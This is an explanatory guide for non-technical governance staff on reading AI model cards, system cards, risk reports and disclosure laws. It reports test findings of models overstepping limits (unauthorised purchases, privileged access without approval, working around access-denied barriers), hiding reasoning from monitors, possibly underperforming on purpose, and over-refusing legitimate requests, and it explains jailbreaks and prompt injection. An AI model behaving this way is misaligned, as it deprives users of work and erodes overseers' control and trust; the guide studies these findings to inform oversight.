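# Reading AI model cards, technical reports and safety evaluations for governance decisions

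## The documents and the terms needed to read them

Model cards, system cards, technical reports and risk reports are documents in which developers of artificial intelligence (AI) models describe what they built, how they tested it and what they did about the dangers they found. Government institutes and non-profits publish evaluations of some of the same models. Developers seldom let customers or officials inspect a commercial model's training data or test records, so outsiders deciding whether to use a model have to rely mostly on these documents.

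Many of the people who make governance decisions about AI models are not engineers. A hospital's risk officer, a bank's procurement lead or a ministry official may have to approve a model, attach conditions to its use, monitor it afterwards or refuse it. Suppose a company wants an AI model to handle its purchasing. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test in simulated workplaces in which the model made unauthorised transactions at a rate of 6.8%, or 4.3% when it had instructions on when to stop and ask the user. OpenAI designed the scenarios to provoke mistakes, so neither figure predicts how often the model would err in an ordinary office. After reading them, a governance lead might still let the model compare suppliers but require a person to confirm each payment, ask for a monthly log of payments, or decide against using the model for purchasing.

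### Basic terms

A model is a very large set of numbers that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. A system is the product the customer uses, which includes the model and the instructions, filters, monitoring and account controls around it. OpenAI's protections for teenagers involve both. The company trained the Astra model not to engage in romantic roleplay with users under 18. ChatGPT, the product, also limits some sensitive content and gives parents tools to manage their children's use. A business that builds its own product on Astra gets the training, but it should not assume it gets the parental tools.

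Training sets the numbers in a model. The model first learns to predict text from large collections of data. In a later stage, called reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the numbers are adjusted to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. For example, OpenAI penalises cheating and unauthorised actions at this stage. A model may do well on a test because the test resembles its training, so OpenAI identifies the misbehaviour tests it built only after Astra's training had ended.

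Many current models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. Developers call this the chain of thought and monitor it for signs of trouble. Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator who publishes as thezvi, quoted an example from Gemini 4 Argon, the frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) that Google released in October 2026. While reasoning about whether to tamper with a compiler, the program that turns code into working software, Argon wrote "I will become a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper", then resolved not to do it. The chain of thought is useful evidence, but it is an incomplete record of what produced the answer. OpenAI found that Astra could better control its chain of thought than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and was less likely to include incriminating information in it.

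An agent is a model that uses tools, such as a browser, an email account or a command line, over many steps. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, runs commands on a computer. In a simulation of Codex's use inside OpenAI, Astra sometimes used privileged access without clear approval. A polite final message from an agent proves little, so the tester also has to examine its actions.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. On HealthBench Professional, a benchmark of health questions that clinicians might bring to a model, Astra scored 64.7 out of 100 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 60.5. Scores depend on the scoring rule as well as the questions. Long answers tend to score higher, so OpenAI deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. Without that adjustment, Astra's score is 68.2.

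Safeguards are the protections around a model. Codex, for example, has Auto-review, a second model that checks certain commands before they run and blocks those it classifies as unsafe. OpenAI switched safeguards off for many of the tests in the Astra card to see how the model behaves by itself. A poor result in such a test may overstate the danger of the finished product, but it may reflect fairly accurately the danger to a customer whose safeguards are weaker than OpenAI's.

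In red-teaming, people or programs attack a system on the developer's behalf to find its weaknesses before others do. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, runs bug bounties, which pay members of the public who find ways past its protections. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes an automated attacker that Anthropic compared with the bounties it ran between April and September 2026. The company's goal was for the attacker to match or exceed what all the participants could find together, and it declared that goal met in October.

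The attacks take two main forms, which differ in who the attacker is. In a jailbreak, the user words a request to get help that the model should refuse, such as help with a cyberattack. In a prompt injection, someone else plants instructions in material that the model will read, such as an email telling an AI office assistant to forward a client's files. (OpenAI also calls it "direct" prompt injection when the user tries to override the instructions of the company running the product.) A firm that gives an agent only to trusted staff may care little about jailbreaks but a great deal about prompt injection, because strangers can still email its staff.

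### From the model card to the system card

The model card was created to address a narrower problem. Researchers had found that commercial face recognition systems made more errors on some groups of people than on others, and these errors came to light only once the systems were in use. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), presented at a conference in January 2019, proposed that every released model come with a one- or two-page record.

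"Model Cards for Model Reporting" suggests nine sections for a model card. "Model details" identifies the developer, date and version, so that readers can link a known fault to the right release. "Intended use" lists the purposes and users the developer had in mind and the uses to avoid, an idea borrowed from warning labels on food and toys. "Factors" covers the groups and conditions that might change the results, "metrics" explains how the developer measured performance, and "evaluation data" describes the examples used to measure it. "Training data" gives the same detail about the material the model learned from, where possible. "Quantitative analyses" breaks the results down by group, because a single average can hide differences. The last two sections are "ethical considerations" and "caveats and recommendations".

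The paper's sample card, for a smile detector, shows that when the detector labelled older men as smiling, it was wrong much more often than for other groups. The card also lists emotion detection as an unsuitable use. With this information, an adopter could reasonably accept the detector for picking out cheerful holiday photographs but reject it for screening job applicants.

Mitchell and colleagues intended model cards for readers including policymakers and organisations considering adoption. They warned that a card's accuracy depends on the integrity of whoever writes it, doubted that standardisation could prevent misleading cards any time soon, and recommended outside audits as well. They also conceded that developers might not be able to describe proprietary training data in full, and large developers have left out such details. In Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, part of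 an index of disclosure by AI companies, Google scored zero on whether it disclosed which of its own products supplied the most usage data for training.

The format spread anyway. *What's documented in AI* (2024) analysed some 32,000 cards and found that they had a moderate effect on how often people download a model. But the format fitted large language models badly. These models learn from text and respond to requests on almost any subject, so their uses can't be listed briefly, as a smile detector's can. Some of their users will set out to do harm, and their behaviour in a product depends on filters and instructions as well as on training. Developers therefore began to write system cards, which cover both the model and the system around it. OpenAI published one for GPT-4 in March 2023.

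Tests for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, became a standard part of these longer documents. By late 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, could compare developers on these tests. Its *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists what each developer tested and how much it disclosed about its methods, with page references to system cards and technical reports.

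Companies' public promises added to the pressure to publish safety documents. When Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without one, critics told Fortune (2025) that the company had broken commitments made at a White House meeting in July 2023 and at an international summit in 2024. Google called this inaccurate. It then published a six-page model card, which one governance expert described to Fortune as "meager", and promised a fuller technical report.

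The names of these documents were never standardized, so a reader has to classify a document by its contents. Fortune's reporters treated "system card" and "model card" as synonyms. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) is called a model card but has the contents of a system card, with tests of abuse potential, "concerning propensities" and knowledge that could serve both peaceful and harmful ends.

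### The documents in use now

| Document | Author | Purpose | Usual length | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model card | Developer | Describe one model, its uses, results and limitations | A few pages to about 15 | What is this model, and what is it for? |
| System card | Developer | Report safety tests and safeguards at release | Often 100 pages or more | How does the model behave under test, and what protections surround it? |
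| Technical report | Developer's researchers | Explain design, training and performance | From under 20 pages upwards | How did the developer build it, and how well does it perform? |
| Risk report | Developer | Argue how much severe risk several models pose | 80 pages or more | How likely is severe harm, given the safeguards? |
| Safety framework | Developer | Fix which capabilities call for which safeguards | A dozen pages or more | What did the developer undertake to do before it saw the results? |
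| Outside evaluation | Government institute, non-profit or specialist firm | Test a model, or check the developer's reasoning | A web post to a full report | Does anyone else reach the same findings? |

Google divides its material for Gemini 4 Argon between a model card and a safety report, which run to 14 and 217 pages by thezvi's count. Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, describes model cards as "simple, structured overviews" on its *Model cards* page and refers readers to its safety reports for full results. On red-teaming, the Argon card contains little more than the statement that results "satisfied required launch thresholds", so readers who want the reasons for that verdict need the safety report. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which serves as a system card, has separate chapters on how the company rates the severity of a jailbreak, on cyber and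 biological misuse, and on loss of human control.

OpenAI puts its safety findings in one system card per major release and adds to that card later. Within four weeks of Astra's launch, the company had added material to the Astra card on two related models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and on dots, a line of always-on agents that run on Astra. A buyer of dots therefore needs the system card for Astra.

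Anthropic publishes system cards at release and, separately, periodic risk reports. According to thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the company's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, calls for a risk report every three to six months that covers threat models, evidence, protective measures and a review of past decisions. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) also covers unreleased models and is written as an explicit argument. Its chapter on models that might act against their developer's wishes rests on eight numbered claims, including that the models are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities" and that expected harm from known misalignment (behaviour that departs from what the developer intended) is low. Each claim has its own supporting section, and a list of limitations follows. A reader who rejects one claim can therefore see which other conclusions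 depend on it, which is much harder with a system card.

Outside evaluators can review such an argument directly. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the non-profit evaluator METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models concerned was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. METR had seen a private version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from the review. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* is broader, pooling two years of the government body's tests to show how quickly capabilities are rising. This helps in deciding how often to review an approval, but much less in choosing between two named products.

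Technical reports and safety frameworks have narrower uses for a governance lead. *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (El Abd et al., 2026) is a 17-page research paper on a family of open models from Google, written for people who work on language models. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets out the steps from identifying a risk to deciding whether to accept the remaining risk. It contains no results for any model, but the reader can check later results against it.

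### Disclosure, argument and announcement

Developers use the same release document to disclose facts that outsiders could not otherwise get, to argue that the release is acceptably safe, and to help launch a product. The Astra card opens like a press release, announcing that OpenAI is releasing its most capable broadly deployed model to date. OpenAI also published the card's opening summary as a separate page, *Safety overview*. Google did something similar on 13 October 2026, when it updated the Argon model card. That day, Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced general access to the model in *Gemini 4 Argon*, and Dragan and Popa (2026) presented the company's approach to the model's safety in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*.

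Wording written for a product launch can claim more than the test results support. On the product page, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI calls Astra the smartest and most aligned model in the world. Most of the alignment tests in the system card compare Astra with earlier OpenAI models, chiefly GPT-5.6 Sol, so the results can support the claim that Astra is better aligned than Sol but not a ranking against Anthropic's or Google's models. Even a fair comparison with an earlier model may not be the one a buyer needs. In one test, when the model ran into a barrier such as an access-denied error, Sol tried to get around it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. Despite this large improvement, a bank may still find 19% too high for its intended use.

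The choice of comparison can also make a model look better than it is. thezvi complains that Google compared Argon with Gemini 3.8 Flash on some measures and Gemini 3.1 Pro on others, so that Argon always came out ahead, most plainly on sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. This is one critic's view, and a developer can have innocent reasons for switching baselines, such as never having run the newer test on an older model. But a reader who sees the baseline change from table to table should ask for the missing comparisons.

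The documents are still useful as disclosure. Five of the seven points in OpenAI's summary are improvements or new protections. The other two are that Astra has reached the level of cyber capability OpenAI calls Critical and that its reasoning has become harder to monitor. OpenAI adds that under adversarial conditions Astra could underperform on purpose without its monitors noticing. Findings like these could hurt sales, so they deserve more weight than the praise around them, even though a few frank admissions also earn a company credibility.

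The safety argument is also about whether the developer should release the model to a very wide public. An adopter needs to know whether the model suits a particular use, and the "intended use" section of the original model card was meant to help with that. For a general-purpose model, that section has lost most of its content. thezvi sums up Argon's intended uses as essentially everything where more intelligence helps, and its stated limitations as those of frontier models in general, plus occasional slowdowns. A hospital that wants Argon to draft discharge letters has to search the 217 pages for a test that resembles that task, and run its own test if it finds none.

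## Finding the right documents and matching them to the product

The company that wants an AI model to handle its purchasing may buy a tool from a software vendor rather than a model directly from OpenAI. The vendor may advertise the tool as "powered by GPT-6", which could mean at least three models: GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. These differ in ability, resistance to attack and the protections around them, so the governance lead has to find out which model the product uses before looking for documents about that model.

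### Identifying what the product runs

The vendor should be able to give the model's full name and its identifier, the exact string that software uses to call it. For Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, the identifier is claude-fable-5-2, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*. A family name isn't enough, because developers reuse family names. GPT-5.6 and GPT-6, for example, each have a Sol and a Luna model. Even a full name can cover several versions. OpenAI warns that the comparison figures for older models in the Astra card may come from later versions than the ones it tested at launch. The vendor should therefore also be able to say whether the product stays on one fixed version or changes whenever the developer updates the model.

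Some products choose among models automatically. In November 2025, OpenAI said that GPT-5.1 Auto routes each query to the model best suited to it. A product like that needs a file for every model it can call.

The next step is to establish the model's configuration, meaning the settings and protections it runs under. One setting is reasoning effort, which controls how much the model reasons before it answers. For an August 2026 update to GPT-5.6, OpenAI ran its safety tests at the lowest reasoning settings in use, because most usage happens there, and its capability tests at the highest. If a vendor runs that model at high effort, its customers get a different setting from the one used in the published safety tests.

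The protections on a model can also depend on whether people reach it through the developer's own app, a cloud company, or an application programming interface (API), which lets other firms' software send requests to the model. OpenAI, for example, monitors Astra for misalignment when the model uses tools. A separate system reviews the agent's reasoning and actions for signs that it is exceeding the user's instructions, and can pause the conversation. OpenAI does not apply this monitoring in its Chat Completions API, because the model cannot reason and use tools at the same time there. The monitoring does run in the company's Responses API, but when a request carries no lasting conversation record, the system can send an alert but cannot reconstruct the whole episode or pause it automatically. Two purchasing tools built on Astra could therefore differ in whether OpenAI's monitoring can stop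 a bad order midway, because their programmers set up access to the model differently.

### Collecting the documents

The best place to start is the developer's index of safety documents, since searching for the model's name can miss an appendix. On OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page, GPT-6.1 Terra appears as an addendum to the Astra card, while GPT-6 Cyber has its own system card. The page also lists an addendum to a "GPT-6 Luna System Card", dated 29 October 2026, although OpenAI first documented Luna in an appendix to the Astra card.

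That appendix can change a decision, because anyone who read only the card's main text would credit a Luna-based product with Astra's results. OpenAI tested each model on a fixed set of adversarial prompts with the production safeguards off. On high-risk biology, Astra refused 97.3% of the prompts, GPT-6 Sol 85.8% and GPT-6 Luna 73.8%. On cybersecurity, the figures were 91.5%, 79.8% and 87.5% respectively. OpenAI adds that some of Luna's higher scores may reflect a broader tendency to refuse requests, including legitimate ones. A buyer might find that such a tool refuses ordinary work.

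The safeguards differ too. OpenAI treats Sol and Luna as having High cyber capability, one level below Astra's Critical, and gives them the safeguards it designed for their GPT-5.6 namesakes. The GPT-5.6 system card describes those safeguards. A file on a Luna-based product therefore needs the appendix for Luna's results, the main text of the Astra card for the test methods, the GPT-5.6 card for the safeguards, and the October updates.

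The file also needs the safety framework that was in force when the developer made its assessment. Frameworks change between models, so a reader who checks an older card against the current framework may be using the wrong rules. Anthropic assessed Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 under version 3.1 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, and Claude Opus 4.8 under version 3.3, which had a reworded threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. For Claude Mythos 5, it also applied its Frontier Compliance Framework.

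Outside evaluations come last because they are the easiest to match to the wrong product. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 explains that outside evaluators may receive different versions of a model, some without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. Results from such a version can show what the model is able to do, but not how often the finished product would agree to do it.

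The lead should keep a copy of every document and record the dates it was published, last changed and downloaded. The lead should also record the date the vendor began using the model, since vendors can switch models without renaming their product.

### One model in several products

Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 have the same weights, the numerical values learned in training. Anthropic offers Mythos only to vetted partners and sells Fable to everyone. Fable has added classifiers, programs that detect requests about subjects such as cyberattacks and biology and keep the model from answering them. One system card covers both products. Anthropic ran some tests on Mythos to see what the model can do and others on Fable to see what ordinary users get. It notes which product each test used, and readers need to keep track of this when they use the results.

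Safeguards can greatly change a model's test results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 includes CyberGym, a benchmark in which the model tries to reproduce known software flaws. Opus 4.8 succeeded on 78.8% of the tasks without safeguards and on 1.0% with them. Ordinary customers get something close to the version with safeguards, but Anthropic lets security professionals apply for exemptions from the blocks. A firm with an exemption should plan around the 78.8% figure.

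When a model's safety classifiers block a request, another model may answer it. If Fable 5's classifiers trigger in Anthropic's apps, the request passes automatically to the most recent Claude Opus model, and the user is notified. The company's main API refuses by default and gives a reason, although developers can opt in to the fallback. Help Net Security reports that with Fable 5.2, Opus 4.8 answers blocked cybersecurity requests and Opus 5 answers blocked biology requests. A biotechnology company using Fable 5.2 may therefore get many of its answers from Opus 5 and should read that model's card as well. Upgrades can also change how often another model answers, since Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing.

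Vendors also make their own changes. The simplest is a wrapper, a product that sends users' requests to another company's model and adds the vendor's own instructions, tools and filters. The developer's findings about the model still apply to a wrapper, but its findings about its own product, such as ChatGPT with its protections for teenagers, may not.

When the vendor fine-tunes a model, it trains the model further, perhaps on thousands of past purchase orders, and so changes the weights that the developer tested. The developer's card describes the model before this training. Fine-tuning may or may not have weakened the model's refusals and its resistance to prompt injection, and finding out requires a new test. Usually only the vendor can run one before the sale.

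The developer of an open-weight model, such as one of Google's Gemma models, publishes the weights so that anyone can run the model on their own machines. Whoever runs it decides which filters and monitoring it has, if any. The relevant results in the model card are therefore those for the model without added safeguards, and the safeguards to assess are the host's. One advantage of open weights for oversight is that the developer cannot change a copy the customer already holds. A hospital that stores its own copy knows it is still running the version it approved.

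### When a card relies on another model's assessment

A system card can rely on an assessment of a different model. Anthropic's policy requires a published risk analysis only when a model is "significantly more capable" than all the models whose risks it has already analysed in public. Anthropic judged Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, to be less capable overall than Claude Mythos Preview, which it had assessed in April. So instead of writing a new risk report, it put a shorter update in the Opus 4.8 system card and relied on the earlier assessment for much of the rest.

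The reasoning is that if a stronger model fell short of a dangerous threshold, a weaker one does too. This spares the developer some slow and expensive work. For chemical and biological risks, Anthropic ran only automated tests on Opus 4.8, with no expert red-teaming or uplift trials, in which people attempt a task with the model's help. The shortcut is sound when the new model is no better at anything that matters to the threat, the earlier assessment was good, the threshold still means the same thing, and the new model is released no more widely and with protections at least as strong. The Opus 4.8 card contains enough detail to check most of these conditions, and not all of them clearly hold.

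Anthropic reports two automated biology tests on which Opus 4.8 scored higher than Mythos Preview. In one, the model designs DNA fragments that could evade screening by companies that make DNA to order. Opus 4.8 succeeded for seven of ten pathogens and Mythos Preview for none. Anthropic believes that its grading script wrongly penalised a reasonable approach that Mythos Preview took, and says that it doesn't rely on this test for decisions about thresholds. If so, the test is not evidence for or against the claim that Opus 4.8 is weaker. In the other test, the model predicts how well RNA sequences will perform. Opus 4.8 was slightly better across all sequences (0.786 against 0.768, where 1 is a perfect ranking) but much worse among the best ones (−0.029 against 0.214), which are the ones that someone designing new sequences needs to pick out.

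Both explanations are plausible. Still, "weaker overall" describes an average, and the shortcut works only if the model is weaker on each ability that matters. Anthropic also calculated that average, its general capability score, from 11 evaluations for Opus 4.8, compared with 25 for earlier launches.

The threshold had also changed. Under the old wording, a model crossed it if it could "significantly help" threat actors make weapons far more damaging than COVID-19. Under the new wording, the model must be able to substitute for scarce human experts, but the weapon need only be comparable to COVID-19 or worse. Because the new wording raises the capability required and lowers the damage required, a verdict under one version does not automatically hold under the other. Anthropic calls the change a clarification and says that its earlier arguments work for both. To judge that claim, a reader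 has to check the original reasons in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview.

Access had also changed, and Anthropic did extend its analysis to cover this. It had not made Mythos Preview generally available, but it was releasing Opus 4.8 to everyone, so it considered two more ways a misaligned model could do serious harm, by undermining research at other AI developers and by undermining decisions within major governments. It rated monitoring as only a weak protection in both cases, because Anthropic sees far less of what happens at a customer than of what happens internally. A ministry considering Opus 4.8 would find its situation discussed in this update but not in the assessment it builds on.

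The shortcut doesn't work at all for questions that don't depend on how capable a model is. A weaker model may be easier to fool. Anthropic found Opus 4.8 somewhat less robust than Opus 4.7 in several agent settings, including against prompt injection, although it says its safeguards close the gap in practice. The purchasing tool has to read suppliers' emails, so its resistance to prompt injection matters more than any comparison with Mythos Preview on virology.

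A developer also cannot apply an earlier model's conclusion to a model that is stronger than everything before it. Anthropic says it re-evaluated the threshold for automated research directly for Mythos 5 because that model advanced the frontier. When a card does rely on an earlier model's conclusion, the file should name the model the company tested in depth, with the date and the framework version.

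### What developers have to disclose

The law partly determines how much of this file is public. The table lists the main duties in the European Union, California and New York.

| Rule | Published for everyone | Given only to regulators or customers | What the developer may withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 53 (applies since 2 August 2025) | A summary of the content used for training | Technical documentation, with test results, for regulators on request; information on capabilities and limitations for firms that build on the model | Trade secrets and confidential business information, from firms that build on the model |
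| EU Code of Practice (July 2025, voluntary) | Summaries of the safety framework and the model's risk report, where needed to assess or reduce systemic risk | The full framework and risk report, for the EU's AI Office | Details that would weaken safeguards; sensitive commercial information |
| California's SB 53 (in force since 1 January 2026) | A transparency report for each new frontier model; from large developers, also a safety framework and summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments | Summaries of risks from the developer's internal use of its models, for a state office | Trade secrets; details affecting cybersecurity, public safety or national security |
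| New York's RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Largely the same as California | A disclosure statement from large developers, for a new state office | Largely the same as California |

Under the EU AI Act, the general public is entitled to less information about a general-purpose model than regulators and firms that build products on it. The Act's duties for these models fall on the provider, the company that places the model on the European market. The European Commission has had powers to enforce these duties since August 2026, but models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Annex XII of the Act lists what providers must give firms that build on their models, including information about acceptable uses, input formats, licence terms and training data. It does not list safety test results, which belong to the documentation that the provider keeps for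 regulators.

Providers of open-source models are exempt from the duties to regulators and to firms building on the model, unless the model is powerful enough to count as a systemic risk. Those who fine-tune a model seldom become providers themselves. Commission guidelines from July 2025 suggest that they do so only when the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

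The Code of Practice is one way for providers to show that they comply. Signatories commit to answering downstream firms' requests for further necessary information within 14 days, except in exceptional circumstances. The Code also allows a form of inherited assessment, since a signatory need not publish a summary for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed. A European customer should send its request to the company that provides the model in the European Economic Area, which for Claude models is Anthropic Ireland, Limited.

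*California SB 53* (2025) requires more public disclosure. It applies to developers of frontier models, which it defines as models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. According to the law firm ZwillGen, when these developers release a new or substantially modified model, they must publish its release date, languages, types of output, intended uses, general restrictions on use and a way to contact the developer. Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must also publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results, and disclose whether outside evaluators took part. Developers can meet these requirements in a system card or model card, so there may be no separate report.

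SB 53 requires a developer that redacts something to describe the kind of information removed and the reason, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and to keep the full text for five years. An unexplained redaction is therefore a good reason to write to the developer. Summaries of risks from a developer's internal use are not made public. They go to California's Office of Emergency Services, and a California Legislature analysis of the bill describes them as confidential.

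New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (New York State Senate, 2026) closely follows California's law and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original in December 2025 and the final version in March 2026. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the amendment defines large developers by revenue instead of computing power. The Act covers frontier models developed, deployed or operating in New York and, like California's law, accepts a system card as the transparency report. Under *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* (Public.Law, 2026), a new state office will publish a list of the large developers that have filed disclosure statements. From 2027 a governance lead can use it to check whether a model's developer has filed. The details may still change because the law lets the office make rules (Pozza, Scott and White,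 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*).

These laws leave large gaps for a buyer. The two American ones concern catastrophes, such as mass deaths or damage above a billion dollars, so a developer can comply fully without disclosing whether its model invents facts in discharge letters. They also don't cover smaller developers, though the California Legislature conceded in SB 53's findings that models from smaller companies may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future. SB 53 places its duties on developers, not on the businesses that use their models (MultiState, 2025), so a vendor that builds a purchasing tool on Astra doesn't have to publish a system card for the tool. The vendor may still have to document training data under an older California law, described in the opening of the California Legislature's *SB 53*, which covers generative AI systems and substantial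 modifications of them.

### What to ask the vendor

Where the public file stops short of the product, the rest has to come from the vendor. For the purchasing tool, a written request would cover these points:

- The identifier of every model the product can call, including any fallback, and whether the vendor will give notice before changing one.
- The access route and the cloud host. If the model is Astra, which of OpenAI's interfaces does the tool use, and does OpenAI's misalignment monitoring cover it there?
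- Who receives alerts. OpenAI can send them to its enterprise customers, which in this case means the vendor, so the buyer needs to know whether the vendor passes them on and how quickly.
- Whether the vendor attaches a safety identifier to each end user's requests. OpenAI uses these to act against a single abusive user, which lowers the chance that other customers suffer for it.
- The reasoning effort, the tools the agent can use, and the limits on what it may buy without a person's approval.
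- Any fine-tuning, with a description of the data and the results of safety tests that the vendor ran afterwards. For an open-weight model, also the exact release, any compression of the weights, and the filters the host has added.
- The documentation that the vendor received from the developer under Article 53 of the EU AI Act, or the parts of it that the vendor is free to share.
- How long the vendor and the developer keep the data. Anthropic keeps data from many users of its newest models for 30 days for safety monitoring, while customers with zero retention at OpenAI may get no detailed explanation when the monitor stops an agent.
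- The vendor's own tests on purchasing tasks, with the number of attempts and the number of failures.

The buyer should date the vendor's answers and file them with the published documents. Some vendors will decline to share their instructions or training data, and a buyer can often work around that by running its own tests. But if a vendor won't name the model, the buyer cannot tell which system card, if any, applies to the product.

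## A first reading: listing the claims and what is missing

Suppose the vendor replies that the purchasing tool runs on Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released on 22 September 2026. The governance lead now knows which system card to open and has perhaps two hours for it. That is too little time to read a document of 100 to 250 pages properly, but enough to find the main claims, write down the evidence for each and note what the developer left out. The lead can then choose the few pages that need a slower reading.

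### A reading order for two hours

The table shows one reading order applied to Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 5 (June 2026, about 145 pages) and Google's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon (217 pages). The times are a rough guide.

| Minutes | What to read | Pages in the Sonnet 5 card | Pages in the Argon report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Change log | None at the front | None at the front |
| 20 | Summary | 2–3 | 5–7 |
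| 20 | Threshold decisions | 11–12, then the conclusions on 23, 25 and 27 | The conclusions on 31, 39, 53 and 72 |
| 15 | Limitations | 90–93 | 31 (evaluation awareness) and 86 (key assumptions) |
| 10 | Outside testing | 9 and 57 | 19–20, 30, 38 and 52 |
| 40 | Sections on the intended use (here, purchasing) | 56–65 (prompt injection) and 80–82 (actions on the model's own initiative) | Section 6 (prompt injection) |
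| 10 | Gaps in the notes | – | – |

A first reading starts with the change log because a correction can overturn a claim in the main text. In November 2025, Anthropic corrected its model card for Claude Opus 4.5. The company had written that it trained the model only on the public training puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark of visual puzzles, but it had also trained on the public test puzzles. The scores in the card were still valid because they came from a separate set that the model had not trained on, but anyone who had saved the first version had a false statement about the training data.

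The lead should copy out every claim in the summary that might affect the decision, favourable or not. The lead should read the threshold decisions next, because it is quicker to read the conclusions before the tests behind them. Some of these sections are intentionally less detailed. Anthropic explains in the Sonnet 5 card that once it has the safeguards a threshold requires, it may analyse in less detail whether the model crosses that threshold. The argument for a claim such as "the risk remains low" may also be in an earlier assessment, as with Opus 4.8.

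Limitations seldom have their own chapter. In the Sonnet 5 card, most of them are under "Reliability of this assessment", where Anthropic discusses whether the model recognised it was being tested and whether it might have underperformed on purpose. Anthropic believes Sonnet 5 can largely tell tests from real use, but has so far seen only modest effects on the model's behaviour. This qualifies every behavioural result in the card, so the lead should know it before reading them.

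Two statements on page 9 of the same card are worth copying: Anthropic ran most of the tests itself, and each result comes from the final version of the model with safeguards on, unless otherwise noted. With that default written down, the lead only has to look for exceptions.

The lead spends the largest block of time on the pages about the intended use. A hospital that wants help with discharge letters would replace the pages on prompt injection with those on factual hallucinations (87–88) and health benchmarks (136–137). Most readers can skip the chapter on model welfare, which covers the model's apparent preferences and wellbeing. They can also skip the chapter on general capabilities, except for any benchmark that resembles the planned task. In the Sonnet 5 card, these two chapters fill 47 pages, about a third of the document. Readers can usually leave the details of biology experiments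 for later. The lead should list the skipped pages in the file so that a colleague doesn't assume someone has checked them.

### The claim sheet

A complete safety claim has six parts. The Sonnet 5 card includes all six in its claim about the risk that someone uses the model to make a known type of weapon.

| Part | What it should state | Example from the Sonnet 5 card |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Who or what could cause which harm, and how | A person with basic technical training makes a chemical or biological weapon with the model's help |
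| Threshold | The level of ability or behaviour at which the developer must act | The model can "significantly help" such a person, a level Anthropic calls CB-1 |
| Evidence | Results that place the model above or below the threshold | Three automated tests, and a comparison with older models that Anthropic already treats as CB-1 |
| Safeguard | The protections against this threat | Real-time filters, control over who is exempt from them, a bug bounty, security against theft of the weights |
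| Residual risk | The risk that remains with the safeguards in place | "Low but still not negligible" |
| Decision | What the developer did as a result | Released the model with these protections |

The question the lead should ask depends on which part is missing. If the developer reports a test score but no threshold, the lead should ask what score would have stopped the release. If the developer describes a safeguard but gives no evidence that it works, the lead should ask how often it fails.

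The claim sheet is a table of such claims that notes who ran each test, under what conditions, and what is missing. The rows below come from the executive summary of Anthropic's card for Opus 5.5. "Not given" means the summary doesn't include the information, so those entries also show what to look for in the body of the card.

| Claim | Threat and threshold | Evidence, conditions and tester | Safeguard | Residual risk and decision | Still to find |
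|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Strong claim.** Opus 5.5 does about as well as Opus 5, or better, on every prompt injection test reported | Outsiders plant instructions in material the agent reads. Threshold: not given | Anthropic's tests of the model as an agent, without the added production safeguards | Exists in production; not described | Risk not given; released | Attack success rates, number of attempts, any tests left unreported |
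| **Judgement.** Opus 5.5 is far from able to replace Anthropic's research staff | AI research speeds up dangerously. Threshold: AI can replace the researchers, or doubles the pace of development for a sustained period | Abilities at or slightly above those of Claude Mythos 5.1; Anthropic's internal measures of pace; outside testing "consistent" with the conclusion | Not given for this threat | Risk not given for this threat; released | How Anthropic measures pace, and how close the result is to a doubling |
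| **Regression.** Of the models tested, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests least often | A user directs the agent to do harm. Threshold: not given | Anthropic's tests in coding and computer use, without the added production safeguards | Exists in production; effect not given | Risk not given; released | The refusal rate, the other models' rates, and the rate with safeguards on |

The claim about prompt injection is strong because a single table in the card showing Opus 5 clearly ahead would disprove it. But most of its row is empty. Opus 5.5 could match Opus 5 on every test and still obey planted instructions too often for a tool that reads suppliers' emails. The lead should copy the claim's wording from the card, which says "similarly or better". The launch page, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), changes this to "more resistant than Opus 5 to prompt injection".

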